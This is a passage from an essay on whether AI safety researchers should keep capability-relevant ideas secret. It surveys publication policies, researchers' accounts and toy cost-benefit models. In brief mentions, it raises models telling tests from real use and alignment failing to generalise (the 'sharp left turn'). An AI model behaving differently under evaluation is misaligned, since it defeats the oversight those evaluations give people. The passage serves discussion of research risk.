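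Reviewing each case means harmless work doesn't have to wait for someone to overturn a default, but the approach depends on the reviewers' foresight. A reviewer of Anthropic's interpretability work, for instance, would have had to guess that it would inspire outside researchers to design a different architecture, the H3 language model. Anthropic also published much less of its procedure than Conjecture did, so outsiders can't see how it weighs the two sides or how often a paper fails review.

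### Individuals who held back or stopped

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with an interest in neuroscience, decides alone which of his ideas to publish, based on whether he thinks the benefits outweigh the costs. He described this in a comment on *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, a 2023 forum post that criticised safety researchers for letting fear of speeding up AI paralyse them. He finds the process "super annoying and stressful", and wrote, "I never know (and never will know) if I'm making the right decisions". He still considers it far better than a blanket policy.

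Byrnes regularly withholds ideas that, if they are right, others are bound to discover on the way to AGI, so he can wait for them to publish. He may keep thinking about these ideas in the meantime. He is therefore a clear first-hand case of withholding, though he has no committee or outside reviewers to catch his mistakes.

The same forum post quotes a participant in MIRI's research who later regretted having been so careful. The group had avoided discussing its work even with other alignment researchers, the participant explained. They feared that Nate Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking, more than any particular result, would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up progress there. The participant now believed that they hadn't had enough evidence for this and should have shared more.

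Michael Nielsen worked largely on AI from 2011 to 2015 and wrote a free online book about neural networks. He writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) that he began to doubt the wisdom of such work in the second half of the 2010s. He sometimes found the conflict "gut-wrenching" because science was a core part of his identity. He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist and taking the book offline, but these steps seemed short-sighted and reflexive to him without a deeper investigation of the problem.

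None of those options involved keeping a new result secret. Nielsen recognised that taking the book down would have been symbolic, since its contents had been public for years. He is included here because he came close to withdrawing and has explained well the pressure to do so, but his account isn't evidence that he withheld a capability insight.

Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026 because his team at Google DeepMind, its AI division, was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. "I think AI is already progressing too fast", he wrote in a statement reproduced in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues, so his reason is easy to believe. But he withheld his labour, and anything he had already contributed stayed with Google.

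### The same silence for commercial reasons

O'Callahan's motive is much easier to judge than a secretive company's because he gave up a job and said why. Conjecture hid its interest in published techniques for faster training, as a firm worried only about competition would also have done. Conjecture said its rules covered only information that could hasten AGI, not information that would merely harm its reputation. This is useful evidence of its intentions, but outsiders couldn't check how it applied that distinction to projects whose existence it hadn't revealed.

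*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* quotes a passage in which Soares tried to infer a safety motive from DeepMind's behaviour. He wrote that DeepMind had been at the forefront of excitement about AGI from about 2013 to 2016 and then became quieter. It also promoted AlphaStar, its program for playing the video game StarCraft II, less than he thought it could have. He thought there was a very solid chance that DeepMind was deliberately trying not to make AGI research seem attractive, and he praised it for this because the restraint probably hurt its position in the race.

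He may have been right, but AlphaStar may also have interested the public less than earlier systems, or DeepMind may have had business reasons to attract less attention. Soares pointed out that the move was easy to miss. Even if he was right, giving a result less publicity isn't the same as withholding the methods behind it.

According to Mowshowitz, employees of AI companies are also often discouraged from discussing their personal views on extinction risk, which have nothing to do with capability insights. He blames mainly cultural pressure but also a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. This is one commentator's account, but if it is accurate, silence from a company's staff doesn't show that they are protecting the world from dangerous ideas, because some of what they leave unsaid is a warning about extinction risk.

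Besides whether a company uses the idea itself, a good test of its motive is whether it shares the idea with people a competitor would exclude. Conjecture's "private" level allowed it to tell another safety organisation about a project, which a business protecting a trade secret would be much less willing to do. But outsiders would rarely see this happen, because the company would have to reveal something about the secret to prove it had shared it.

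Commercial secrecy may still keep an idea from spreading, whatever the motive. The 2023 forum post complained that people worried about timelines regarded publishing AI research as worse than working in a lab that kept its research private. That ranking has some logic, since a private discovery helps one developer instead of all of them. But if that developer is already in the lead, its discovery may bring powerful AI closer while making it harder for everyone else to anticipate.

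### Why nobody can count the cases

Outsiders usually see no evidence when someone successfully withholds an idea. Conjecture's ideal was that nobody without a need to know would learn even how many secret projects existed, and the more closely its staff kept to this, the less evidence they left. Someone who abandons an idea early leaves even less, because there is no finished result for a colleague to leak or for the researcher to disclose later.

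We know only about the cases that people chose to mention. MIRI and Conjecture announced policies, Byrnes described his habits in an argument about policy, and the MIRI participant was reflecting on a mistake. They are probably not typical of those who withhold ideas, because they were mostly writing for a community that takes withholding seriously and discusses it at length. We would be much less likely to hear about a university researcher who quietly decided not to publish a paper for the same reason. We can't tell from the public record whether a few dozen people have withheld ideas or several thousand.

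A survey wouldn't solve this. Researchers could say they had withheld an idea, but the people running the survey couldn't tell whether it was new or whether it worked. Ten people might be withholding the same idea and be counted as ten cases. Other researchers would have promised their employers not to answer.

Even Byrnes, a well-informed insider, couldn't say whether MIRI was too cautious, because he didn't know what it was withholding. He knew that some alignment researchers thought it was too cautious, and he assumed that others disagreed, or MIRI wouldn't have had its policy. He also wasn't sure that the withheld work should count as alignment research.

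## How can a researcher tell which ideas are dangerous to share?

Byrnes weighs his ideas one at a time and never learns whether he judged them correctly. John Wentworth, one of the researchers Conjecture had in mind as trusted outsiders, has the same problem. He described his rules of thumb in a 2022 forum post. He expected good alignment research to produce capability insights, but he thought theorists could safely publish most of their work because almost nobody would pay attention. He didn't much trust his own judgement on security, so he asked readers to argue with him. Several did, and Byrnes changed Wentworth's mind on an important point.

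### "Nobody cares"

Wentworth calls his default model "nobody cares". He says that nobody tries to use the median paper, that it gets about zero citations from anyone except its own authors, and that most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it. A theorist therefore has a good deal of privacy without making any effort to keep ideas secret.

The main reason is the theory-practice gap, the work and further insight needed before a theoretical idea improves a real system. Most ideas never cross it, including most that sound good to intelligent people. One that does usually takes months of work, and often needs a second insight or a component that nobody has built yet. People who build AI systems have seen many clever ideas fail, so they sensibly ignore theory until someone shows that it works.

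An impressive demonstration makes an idea more dangerous to share because it draws attention and shows that the idea works. One commenter asked Wentworth about a hypothetical method that lets a neural network recognise when an input is unlike anything it was trained on. The commenter wanted to know whether the inventor should test it on a large collection of images, to find out whether it works at scale, and then tell no one. An essay about the method would probably attract only a few readers, but good results on a well-known image test would show engineers that someone had already got it to work.

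Reputation has a similar but weaker effect. Engineers can't try everything, so they give more time to people whose earlier ideas worked.

Wentworth mostly advises theorists not to worry about privacy, as long as they publish no impressive demonstrations, aren't well known outside alignment, and aren't working on something that would directly and immediately improve AI systems by a lot.

Researchers who rely on obscurity to share ideas safely have to stay obscure. If one publishes freely for five years and then becomes famous, new readers will go back to the old papers. Wentworth therefore said that such researchers must commit to remaining uninteresting until they are confident that their earlier work is harmless. They might even have to keep a later success secret. That is a lot to ask, but he expected it to matter rarely, because most old theory is unimportant for capabilities.

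### When obscurity isn't enough

If an idea would improve AI systems directly and soon, Wentworth switches to a model he calls "keep it to yourself". He wouldn't publish the idea and might not tell anyone, because even with only a handful of readers, one of them might build it and show it off.

He wouldn't take elaborate precautions either, and could keep his notes in an ordinary online document. In these cases he worries that an idea will spread publicly and add to general progress, and a spy agency that read his files presumably wouldn't publish them.

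The "active adversary" model is for the rare case in which a capable opponent is likely to look for the idea, and the idea offers a very large gain immediately because there is no gap between theory and practice. The researcher then needs security that could withstand a government. Wentworth gave no advice on how to achieve this because he didn't think he was good at it.

A researcher often won't know at first which model applies. Wentworth hoped that most secrecy would last only long enough to test the idea privately on some limited problem. The researcher could then publish if nothing much happened. But a successful test also closes part of the theory-practice gap, so the tested idea is more dangerous than the original hunch.

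Wentworth didn't assume that other alignment researchers were safe to tell, either. Nobody can reliably distinguish a dangerous program from a safe one by looking at it, and he admitted that he runs code without much care. But he trusted colleagues more to keep a secret, since leaking would damage their reputations.

He was relaxed about ideas that someone had already discussed in public. If an idea has been available for years and hasn't caught on, one more mention probably won't change that, unless the person mentioning it has a very large following. He also thought that an idea many people have will probably come out anyway, so he worried less than some about the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several people with the same idea decides for all of them.

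### The people who know what to look for

Byrnes was worried about a few pioneers who work on the next big approach long before anyone else takes it seriously, not about the many ordinary researchers who follow whatever is popular. He compared AI development to a contest to build the fastest vehicle. The newspapers follow two companies that build trains, while someone else is trying to build the first rocket and is stuck because they need better heat-resistant tiles. This person ignores the news about trains and reads everything ever written about such tiles, however obscure.

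Obscurity and the lack of a demonstration give little protection against such a reader. Wentworth applied the argument to his own work on abstraction, a subject with so little technical literature that anyone searching for it could easily find him. A good researcher who spent a few days on his theory could probably recognise its value without a demonstration. He didn't think he could count on readers who came to his work through alignment to absorb its warnings as well. Byrnes was doubtful too. He takes useful ideas from writers whose opinions about alignment he thinks are foolish, and he imagined other people reading him the same way. Wentworth said he was basically convinced and would have to rethink other conclusions that depended on the "nobody cares" model.

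Byrnes's ideal solution is to secretly work out the whole path to AGI and then withhold every idea that lies on it. He admitted that the first step is the hard one, and a researcher who managed it would hold the most dangerous secret in the field. But his proposal usefully corrects Wentworth's rule by showing that immediate usefulness is a poor test of danger, since an idea that is useless to today's engineers can still be exactly what a pioneer needs.

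Another commenter described how someone could follow Wentworth's rule and still do harm. Suppose a large capability gain needs 20 insights. A researcher publishes 19 of them over several years because each looks harmless, and recognises the danger only after finding the last. By then, anyone who reads the published work can find the last one too.

Wentworth guessed that publishing 95% of the insights would shorten the average time before outsiders built the thing by perhaps 10%, and that publishing all of them, without a demonstration, would shorten it by perhaps 20%. He compared the published work to an unfinished software library, which most programmers would ignore in favour of starting again. If outsiders would otherwise have needed ten years, these guesses amount to one year and two years, which doesn't seem small enough to dismiss. He accepted the core of the objection, that work useful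 enough to help alignment is also the work most likely to help capabilities, so a researcher is most likely to regret publishing when the research was worth doing.

One commenter raised the opposite objection, calling the model self-defeating because a theory that nobody notices can't make AI safer unless its author builds AGI alone. Somebody has to find the theory, fund it and extend it. Many talented people also want recognition, and a deliberately obscure field can't give them much.

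The reply was that people who think seriously about alignment will know which questions to search for, so they can find relevant work even if it is obscure. This is fair, but it relies on the same kind of determined search as Byrnes's rocket builder. Obscurity deters casual readers, but serious ones can still find the idea, whatever they intend to do with it.

The model also assumes that readers have little time. Developers train language models on public writing, and one commenter pointed out that an AI system does have time to look at everything. The commenter thought this was mostly good because it could make AI better at alignment research, and another replied that it hardly mattered. But the problem goes beyond training data. If a company can have AI systems read a whole literature and try whatever looks promising, an idea is much less protected by busy engineers ignoring it than it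 was in 2022.

### Adding up the effects

Some people in the same discussion wanted a rule that weighs a paper's benefits against its harms. One proposal was to publish any research with a higher ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress than the average for all AI research. Almost any paper that helps alignment at all would pass, because so much AI research, such as work on faster chips, does nothing for alignment.

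A commenter turned this into a small mathematical model. AI arrives when the world has accumulated *C* units of capability research. The rest of the world produces *r* units of alignment research for each unit of capability. A new paper adds *c* units of capability and *a* units of alignment. Everyone else then needs to supply only *C* − *c* units of capability before AI arrives, so the total amount of alignment at that point is

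*a* + *r*(*C* − *c*).

Without the paper, the total would have been *rC*. The paper changes it by *a* − *rc*, which is an improvement if *a*/*c* is greater than *r*.

Suppose that *C* is 100 and *r* is 0.1. Without the paper, the world has a total of 10 units of alignment when AI arrives. A paper with *c* = 2 and *a* = 1 raises that total to 1 + 0.1 × 98, or 10.8. A paper that adds the same amount of alignment but 20 units of capability lowers the total to 1 + 0.1 × 80, or 9.

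More alignment doesn't necessarily improve the outcome, because in the model AI is safe only if the total reaches some required amount, *A*. If *A* is 9, the world would have been fine without the first paper. If it is 50, AI arrives unaligned either way, and the paper makes it arrive slightly sooner. The paper saves the world only if *A* is more than 10 and no more than 10.8. Wentworth made a similar objection to the rule, that beating the average ratio isn't enough to ensure that anyone survives.

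Another commenter preferred to compare the share of the remaining alignment problem that a paper solves with the share of the remaining capabilities problem. This makes sense for someone who roughly knows how much alignment is needed but doesn't know how much the rest of the world will produce. If *A* is 30, the first paper supplies about 3.3% of the alignment needed and 2% of the capabilities, so it helps. If *A* is 80, it supplies only 1.25% of the alignment and still 2% of the capabilities. Without the paper, the rest of the world would have needed to produce 0.8 units of alignment per unit of capability, and now it needs about 0.806. The paper has made things slightly worse, even though it easily passed the other test.

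Two researchers can agree about what a paper contributes but disagree about whether to publish it, because one thinks alignment is much harder than the other does. I suspect many people in these arguments have had this disagreement, and the most pessimistic writers usually want the most secrecy.

Nobody can measure these units, and they may not add up. The commenter who proposed the model called it dubious to assume that they do. Ten papers that find the same flaw in a method don't contribute ten times as much as one. Some alignment work also has to happen in order, as Soares argued when he defended MIRI's policy. If three stages of research each take five years and each depends on the one before, many good papers about the first stage won't help much if AI arrives in ten years.

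*My simple model for alignment vs capability* counts the paths that a result opens up for alignment and for capability, where a path means either further research or an application to a real system. Paths are easier to think about than units of alignment, but a plain count would treat a path to a small improvement the same as a path to a breakthrough.

Paul Christiano, another of Conjecture's possible outsiders, made a rough estimate for safety research as a whole. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a forum post by a newcomer to the field, quotes it. He supposed that 1% to 10% of AI researchers work on existential safety, and that if they ignore side effects, they speed up capabilities about 10% as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. A month of their work then brings capabilities forward by 0.001 to 0.01 months. He also supposed that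 speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety by a month does good. On these figures, the side effects cancel 1% to 10% of the benefit.

This reassuring result depends heavily on the multiplier of ten. Christiano expected that number to rise as more of the world began preparing for AI, because early arrival would then interrupt more useful work. With a multiplier of 100, the side effects would cancel between 10% and all of the benefit. The result is also an average, and a single unusual paper could do far more harm.

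The newcomer tried to adapt the estimate to individual papers but admitted that finding real numbers for them was essentially impossible. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that he struggled to answer such questions about his own work. He thought beginners wildly overestimated the danger of publishing, and that their first projects were very unlikely to matter either way. The newcomer later added a note agreeing with him. Nanda's advice seems right for most beginners, but it relies on how rarely they find anything important, so it doesn't help the occasional one who does.

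### Should nearly everything stay private?

In 2024 Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, argued on LessWrong that people should share nearly all ideas about AI only in private with alignment researchers they trust, and keep the ideas to themselves if they had no suitable way to do that.

Leake argued that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, were working on the easier problem. An idea useful for both would therefore mostly help the people who weren't trying to make AI safe. Leake also thought alignment researchers were, on average, better at working things out for themselves, so they had less to gain from reading other people's ideas.

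This rules out most of Wentworth's exceptions. Leake didn't accept that a small effect was harmless, because the overall danger is the sum of many small effects and a researcher can at least push in the right direction. Leake also gave little weight to an idea already being public, since mentioning it again can still draw attention to it.

Leo Gao, who was sympathetic to caution, replied that Leake underestimated how hard it is to find an idea that helps capabilities a lot. It is also hard to persuade anyone to use such an idea. Researchers have more ideas than they can try, and most want other people to adopt their own approach, but they don't know which ideas are correct. They are likely to ignore a forum post that adds another untested way to train networks, whereas careful experiments might change what they do.

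A second commenter agreed and pointed out that outsiders often don't know what leading companies have already tried. Someone too frightened to investigate an idea may keep believing it is much better than it is. The commenter would still hesitate to publish a simple trick that made training more efficient if small experiments had shown that it worked. But safety researchers rarely get such results by accident, and someone who goes out of their way to test such a trick should probably recognize that they are doing capabilities research.

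Another reply used the imbalance in numbers to argue against Leake. If more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, capabilities research would grow by less than 10% even if every safety researcher switched to it and was equally good at it. If safety researchers stopped publishing and this slowed them down by half, safety research would lose 50%. Not publishing therefore seems to do more harm than good, even with generous assumptions about how much safety work accidentally helps capabilities.

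That calculation assumes that safety research isn't unusually good at producing capability insights. Someone in the thread named RLHF as a counterexample, since it turned OpenAI's text predictors into a widely useful product. The person who made the calculation was sceptical of this example. RLHF is the case that should worry people who rely on averages. But it was also a tested technique with an obvious use, and Wentworth and Gao would have treated that kind of result with more caution than an abstract idea.

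Leake was less absolute in the comments than in the post. Leake said the aim was to make people consider whether to publish, because many published by default. Asked for examples of alignment research that was good to publish, Leake named work on what an AI system should aim at, rather than how to make it aim at anything, and included decision theory and infra-Bayesianism. A commenter asked whether those subjects might also contribute slightly to capabilities, which is a hard question for Leake to answer after arguing that small contributions count.

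I think Gao's argument is more convincing for untested ideas. Leake's argument is strongest for results that come with evidence, where the reader doesn't have to guess whether they will work.

### The case of interpretability

Soares supported interpretability research and thought it was some of the best work that large numbers of people could do in small steps. But in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, posted in 2023, he warned that it shouldn't all stay public indefinitely. He guessed that the field wasn't yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would stunt its growth. If the field ever became good enough to matter, though, he expected researchers to start stumbling on serious capability improvements before they could make AI safe. They would need to start keeping their work private before that happened.

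He hoped for a network of researchers at different organisations who would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should first target open capabilities research, which was a much bigger problem.

The timing makes his advice hard to follow. If researchers wait for the first serious capability improvement, they will already have published most of what led to it. One commenter suggested that this improvement could come sooner because companies might start looking to interpretability for ideas. Most advances had come from people tinkering with network designs to see what worked, but that gets more expensive as models grow.

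*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* suggests sorting projects by what they might lead to. Finding another circuit, a group of connected parts in a network that together do a recognisable job, carries very little risk. Probing, or training a simple detector to read some property from a network's internal activity, is also fairly safe. A fundamental discovery about how networks work is riskier because it could change how people design or train them. The post recommends showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. It also warns that a few discoveries do most of the good and harm, so someone who has published five minor results without incident shouldn't assume that a major one will be safe.

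*Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* (NicholasKross, 2023) argues instead that work is dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of a model's thinking without a reliable way to change it, and less dangerous if it helps people steer the model. A new probe would look worse by this standard than by the other one. Neither standard settles which work is dangerous, because a model that is easier to steer is often a better product too.

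The researchers quoted in the 2023 post also disagreed. One thought publishing almost everything was straightforwardly good. Stephen Casper pointed out that techniques for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse. He added that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Nanda also cared more about the choice of project than about publication. He thought it was worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He found indirect effects too hard to track, and he wanted a large public field.

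A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* suggested studying only the parts of a model that matter for alignment, such as its values, because studying how networks work more broadly will mostly produce insights useful for capabilities. Another replied that broad research is more likely to help with problems nobody yet knows about. Both could be right, in which case the research most likely to help with unknown problems is also the hardest to publish safely.

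### What interpretability has contributed to capabilities

The H3 language model shows how an interpretability finding can influence the design of new models. Anthropic had studied induction heads, parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), the paper that introduced H3, describes small artificial tests meant to mimic this ability to learn from examples in the input. In one test, a model had to remember which symbol came after a special marker and produce it when the marker appeared again. The researchers trained two-layer models on 5,000 examples, replacing attention with different mechanisms to see which could do the task.

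The interpretability work helped the designers decide what a replacement for attention had to be able to do and gave them a way to check for it with little compute, but it didn't supply a component of the new design. Hyena, a later design that built on H3, also drew on the induction-heads research.

People who said in 2023 that interpretability had made no lasting contribution to improving AI were mostly thinking of formal interpretability research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, uses a broader definition. It credits sustained study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". That study includes work on attention sinks, which are positions in the text that attract a surprising amount of a model's attention. Much of this analysis was informal and relied on intuition and experiment. If it counts as interpretability,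 the field's record of improving AI is considerably longer than the 2023 debate suggested.

More recent reviews describe efforts to make interpretability useful. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers increasingly use interpretability findings to edit and steer models as well as to explain them. But models designed from the start to be interpretable still typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks, much as Casper had said. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) covers models that work through a problem in steps before answering. People already use findings about these models to improve their performance while they are running. The survey calls turning the findings into better training methods "a crucial next step".

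These surveys come from people who want the field to succeed, and they can't show what companies do with unpublished findings. But they do weaken one of the assumptions behind "nobody cares". In 2022 Byrnes had to imagine a pioneer who would search obscure research for a missing piece, but by 2026 researchers were openly proposing to search interpretability findings for ways to improve models.

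## Does secrecy hold back safety research itself?

Safety researchers who hide ideas from AI companies usually end up hiding them from each other too. The 2023 essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* accuses these researchers of letting fear paralyse them, and argues that their secrecy hurts safety research far more than it slows AI. ("Timelines" means the time left before very powerful AI arrives.) People who have worked under such secrecy disagree about how much harm it did.

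### Individual withdrawal

The essay sorts attempts to slow AI by who slows down. A government limit applies to everyone, or at least to many people who aren't worried about AI. A voluntary agreement, such as one between OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to temporarily halt capabilities research, applies only to organisations that are already worried. Individual withdrawal applies to one person, who might turn down a job at an AI company, leave an alignment result unpublished or drop a promising line of research. The essay directs its criticism at individual withdrawal.

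One argument against secrecy is that alignment research will get worse if researchers avoid whatever might help capabilities. Nobody can work out how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning something about how to build a general intelligence, so the topics they avoid will include some of the most promising ones. Researchers who can't talk freely will also do poorer work, and the people who build the most advanced systems can't use alignment results they never see.

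Worried people also lose influence if they stay out of AI companies. The companies would hire fewer alignment researchers, and alignment researchers elsewhere would have less computing power and less access to the newest models. If a government then asked AI scientists whether a pause was necessary, it would be asking a field that the worried people had left. In return, AI would arrive somewhat later, but people who see no danger would keep building it. The essay doesn't estimate the length of the delay, so its main comparison is unfinished.

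Byrnes replied that most of these downsides were real but other considerations could outweigh them, and that people should decide case by case. Someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety, for example, could keep checking what they are actually working on, whether they are speaking up as they had planned, and whether their colleagues are swaying them for bad reasons. He also doubted that alignment researchers need the newest models.

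The essay's author answered that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines altogether. The author argued that people fear making things worse more than they value making them better, so they doubt uncertain benefits but readily believe equally uncertain harms. Byrnes thought it was a really bad plan to agree that speeding up AI is harmful and then ignore the harm. Some actions might speed AI up a lot for a tiny benefit, and people who had decided in advance to ignore the harm wouldn't notice.

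Byrnes is right about that, but judging case by case is likely to favour silence, because a researcher deciding whether to publish can much more easily imagine an AI company using the idea than a particular stranger using it to solve an alignment problem.

One commenter defended holding back, arguing that the best alignment work is theoretical and doesn't need large models. Even if that is wrong, the commenter argued, holding back would slow capabilities research more than it slows practical alignment work. This second claim seems doubtful, because so few of the people who could improve AI are safety researchers.

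Another commenter thought success had three parts: solving alignment, getting every leading company to adopt the solution, and making sure nobody later builds an equally powerful system without it. The commenter doubted that a small group "in Berkeley or London carefully not talking to anyone else" could solve alignment, and was very certain it couldn't do the other two.

### Thomas Kwa's year at MIRI

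The essay's main example of excessive secrecy is Thomas Kwa, the MIRI participant who regretted not sharing more with other alignment researchers. He described his experience in detail in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written dialogue in which two LessWrong users questioned him.

Kwa worked on the project from September 2022 to September 2023, full-time until March. The project began with Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Nate Soares loosely mentored the team, talking to them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. Most of the team had little research experience.

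The team started by studying what Soares calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment doesn't. The project gradually became a search for the basic principles of how an ideal goal-directed mind would think. The team usually spent a few days to a few months on an approach, found it too hard or irrelevant, and dropped it.

Soares didn't tell the team most of his specific ideas about these questions, because he thought they were too close to capability insights. As Kwa understood it, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but thought that good researchers could manage without them and that this team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. Kwa never heard some of Soares's reasons for expecting a sharp left turn. This was awkward, because Kwa saw learning to think like Soares as the whole point of the project.

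Kwa had heard former MIRI employees complain about having to build one piece of something without knowing what it was for. His team, by contrast, was given no piece to build and had to find a solution to some part of alignment from scratch, without the ideas that might have helped them decide where to look.

Kwa said team members could share their own ideas freely but needed Soares's approval to pass on anything he had told them to people outside the team. Because their ideas often grew out of his, they would have needed a long conversation before telling an outsider anything, to work out which insights it contained and where each had come from. Kwa said this really discouraged them from sharing at all.

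The team had feared that Soares's way of thinking would reach OpenAI and speed up its progress. In the comments under *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, a reader called this an extraordinary belief, and Kwa responded with very rough estimates. He gave a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for capabilities. Assuming it was useful, he put the chance of it spreading at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if they talked to lots of people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a total risk of about 2% to 7.5%. He had once put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would make the total risk about 7% to 22.5%.

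Those risks aren't negligible if the possible harm is a catastrophe. Kwa also explained why the team had worried that sharing could make the whole project harmful. As beginners, they were unlikely to have a big success, but their work might help capabilities just as much even if they failed.

By the end, Kwa thought the researchers had been too cautious. He reasoned that because they were stuck, they probably hadn't found anything very dangerous and would have benefited more from advice. He also thought a sudden breakthrough was unlikely, so they could have worked openly until they had impressive results, then gone private. A commenter objected that the earlier publications would already have given away much of the information. Kwa replied that machine learning researchers don't act on everything they could in theory deduce, and he guessed that withholding the first impressive paper is fairly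 important. He admitted that this approach works better for specific results than for a way of thinking.

The most concrete harm Kwa described was that the team heard outside criticism too late. They eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who pointed out serious problems with their research and their plan for making it useful. The main one was that their ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists to make easy discoveries likely. Kwa said he would have left the project earlier if he had known this. MIRI had argued that secrecy helps people think more freely, but here it also delayed criticism that could have saved months of work.

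Besides secrecy, Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual research methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. He thought the project would probably have gone better if Soares had told the team everything, but he wasn't sure.

His colleagues were less critical. Gillen thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and guessed that communication problems with Soares had made the project take about twice as long. Barnett was disappointed with their progress and thought they had often lost months on work that Soares didn't find promising, but he felt he had become much better at thinking about alignment. Hebbar was still excited about a research direction he had started in June.

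Soares replied that he had never been keen to mentor. He had been happy to give Hebbar money but reluctant to give much time, and occasional meetings were a compromise that neither of them liked. He also said he had never been confident that any of his ideas would speed up capabilities. He only thought that some might, since most ideas don't work.

Soares then said he had agreed with Hebbar that the team's duty of secrecy was to Hebbar and Hebbar's judgement, not to Soares, though he conceded that this perhaps hadn't reached the others. Kwa also corrected his own account, saying that Soares had insisted on approving what they shared in only a couple of cases, and that the rest of the time they had preferred to ask him. So the team may have kept more secrets than anyone had asked them to. Written lists like Conjecture's, of who knew what and which facts they could repeat, would have been tedious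 for a team of six but might have prevented this.

### Waiting for someone else to publish

Byrnes thinks silence often hinders alignment research very little. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, he discusses work that people can't do, or don't do, until just before AGI arrives, or even afterward. A simple example is checking what would happen if a particular line of an AGI's code had a bug, which nobody can do until the code exists.

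Other alignment researchers sometimes ask Byrnes how he thinks AGI will work. He declines to answer because he thinks his opinions are either wrong or dangerous to share. They protest that an answer would help them make AI safe. In the discussion below the post, he considers a hypothetical case in which he knows a secret, X, that is a key ingredient of AGI, and telling people X would let them work out an alignment idea, Y.

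Byrnes says they should wait. Someone will publish X sooner or later, and then they can work on Y. Until then, they can do other useful research or plan for each possible answer to their question. If a company such as DeepMind discovers X and never publishes it, its own safety team can work on Y. Byrnes would welcome this, because a company whose rivals don't know X can go more slowly.

The weakness of this argument is that Y may take longer than the time left after X comes out. Byrnes himself argues against leaving all safety research until the end, and his reasons also apply to Y. Conceptual work can take years, and so can persuading other people that it is right. Tools need building and testing, and hiring ten times as many people doesn't make the work go ten times faster. By the end, several powerful groups may also be racing to finish.

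Suppose, using invented numbers, that other people will publish X in four years, and that once X is public, AGI takes two years to arrive and Y takes four years to develop. If Byrnes keeps quiet, AGI arrives in six years. If he publishes X today, it arrives in two. Silence is clearly better here, because Y is half finished either way and publishing leaves four fewer years for all other safety research.

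Now suppose that a shortage of computing power will delay AGI for six years whatever anyone publishes. Withholding X is then a serious mistake, because publishing it today leaves plenty of time to finish Y, while waiting for someone else to publish it leaves only two years. Byrnes doesn't expect computing power to be the obstacle once people know how to build AGI, so his advice is consistent with his other views. Someone who does expect it to be the obstacle has much less reason to follow his advice.

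In the first example, though, telling X to a few trusted researchers is better than either silence or publication. They could start on Y today and finish it two years before AGI. Byrnes mentions this option only in a footnote. He worries that he might not know the other researcher well, that the researcher might want to publish, and that secrets can be "a giant awful mess" for everyone who has to keep them. Kwa's experience supports the last point. But if Y is important and takes a long time, sharing X may still be worthwhile.

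If a company never publishes X, outsiders may never work on Y. The outcome would then depend on whether the company's safety team is good enough and whether its managers use their lead to go slowly. Nobody outside the company could check the team's work.

The time left could also be much shorter than two years. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes discusses a scenario in which a small group builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human intelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rather rare in technologies that could make enormous profits. But if one did happen, any safety work that takes years would already have to be finished. This scenario makes the best case for working on Y in secret, because it is the one where publishing the missing idea would be most dangerous, and waiting for the idea to come out would be useless.

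### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

Paul Christiano made a different argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which is mainly about what existing systems can and can't do, whereas Byrnes was talking about ideas for building AGI. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, tested whether language models were becoming capable enough to be dangerous. The team had just published some of its work on GPT-4 and Claude but had left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had tested (programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps). Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more.

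He expected better information to make companies and governments more careful. A company that underestimates its model may not protect it well against theft, or may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments are more likely to act if they can see that AI systems have dangerous abilities. He thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

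He accepted that publishing test results could also speed up AI by attracting investment and showing researchers what to fix. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits at five to ten times the harms. He argued that the people advancing AI fastest already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else.

Christiano also argued that some progress today slows down progress later. If hardly anyone tries to improve agents now, easy improvements will pile up into what researchers call an overhang, and a little investment later could suddenly make AI much more powerful. He guessed that bringing AI forward by one day through better agents would delay later progress by half a day, because some of the easy improvements would already be gone. He also thought that a day later on was worth about twice as much as a day now, since more people would be working on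 the risks and would have more realistic systems to study. The half day gained later would therefore make up for the full day lost now.

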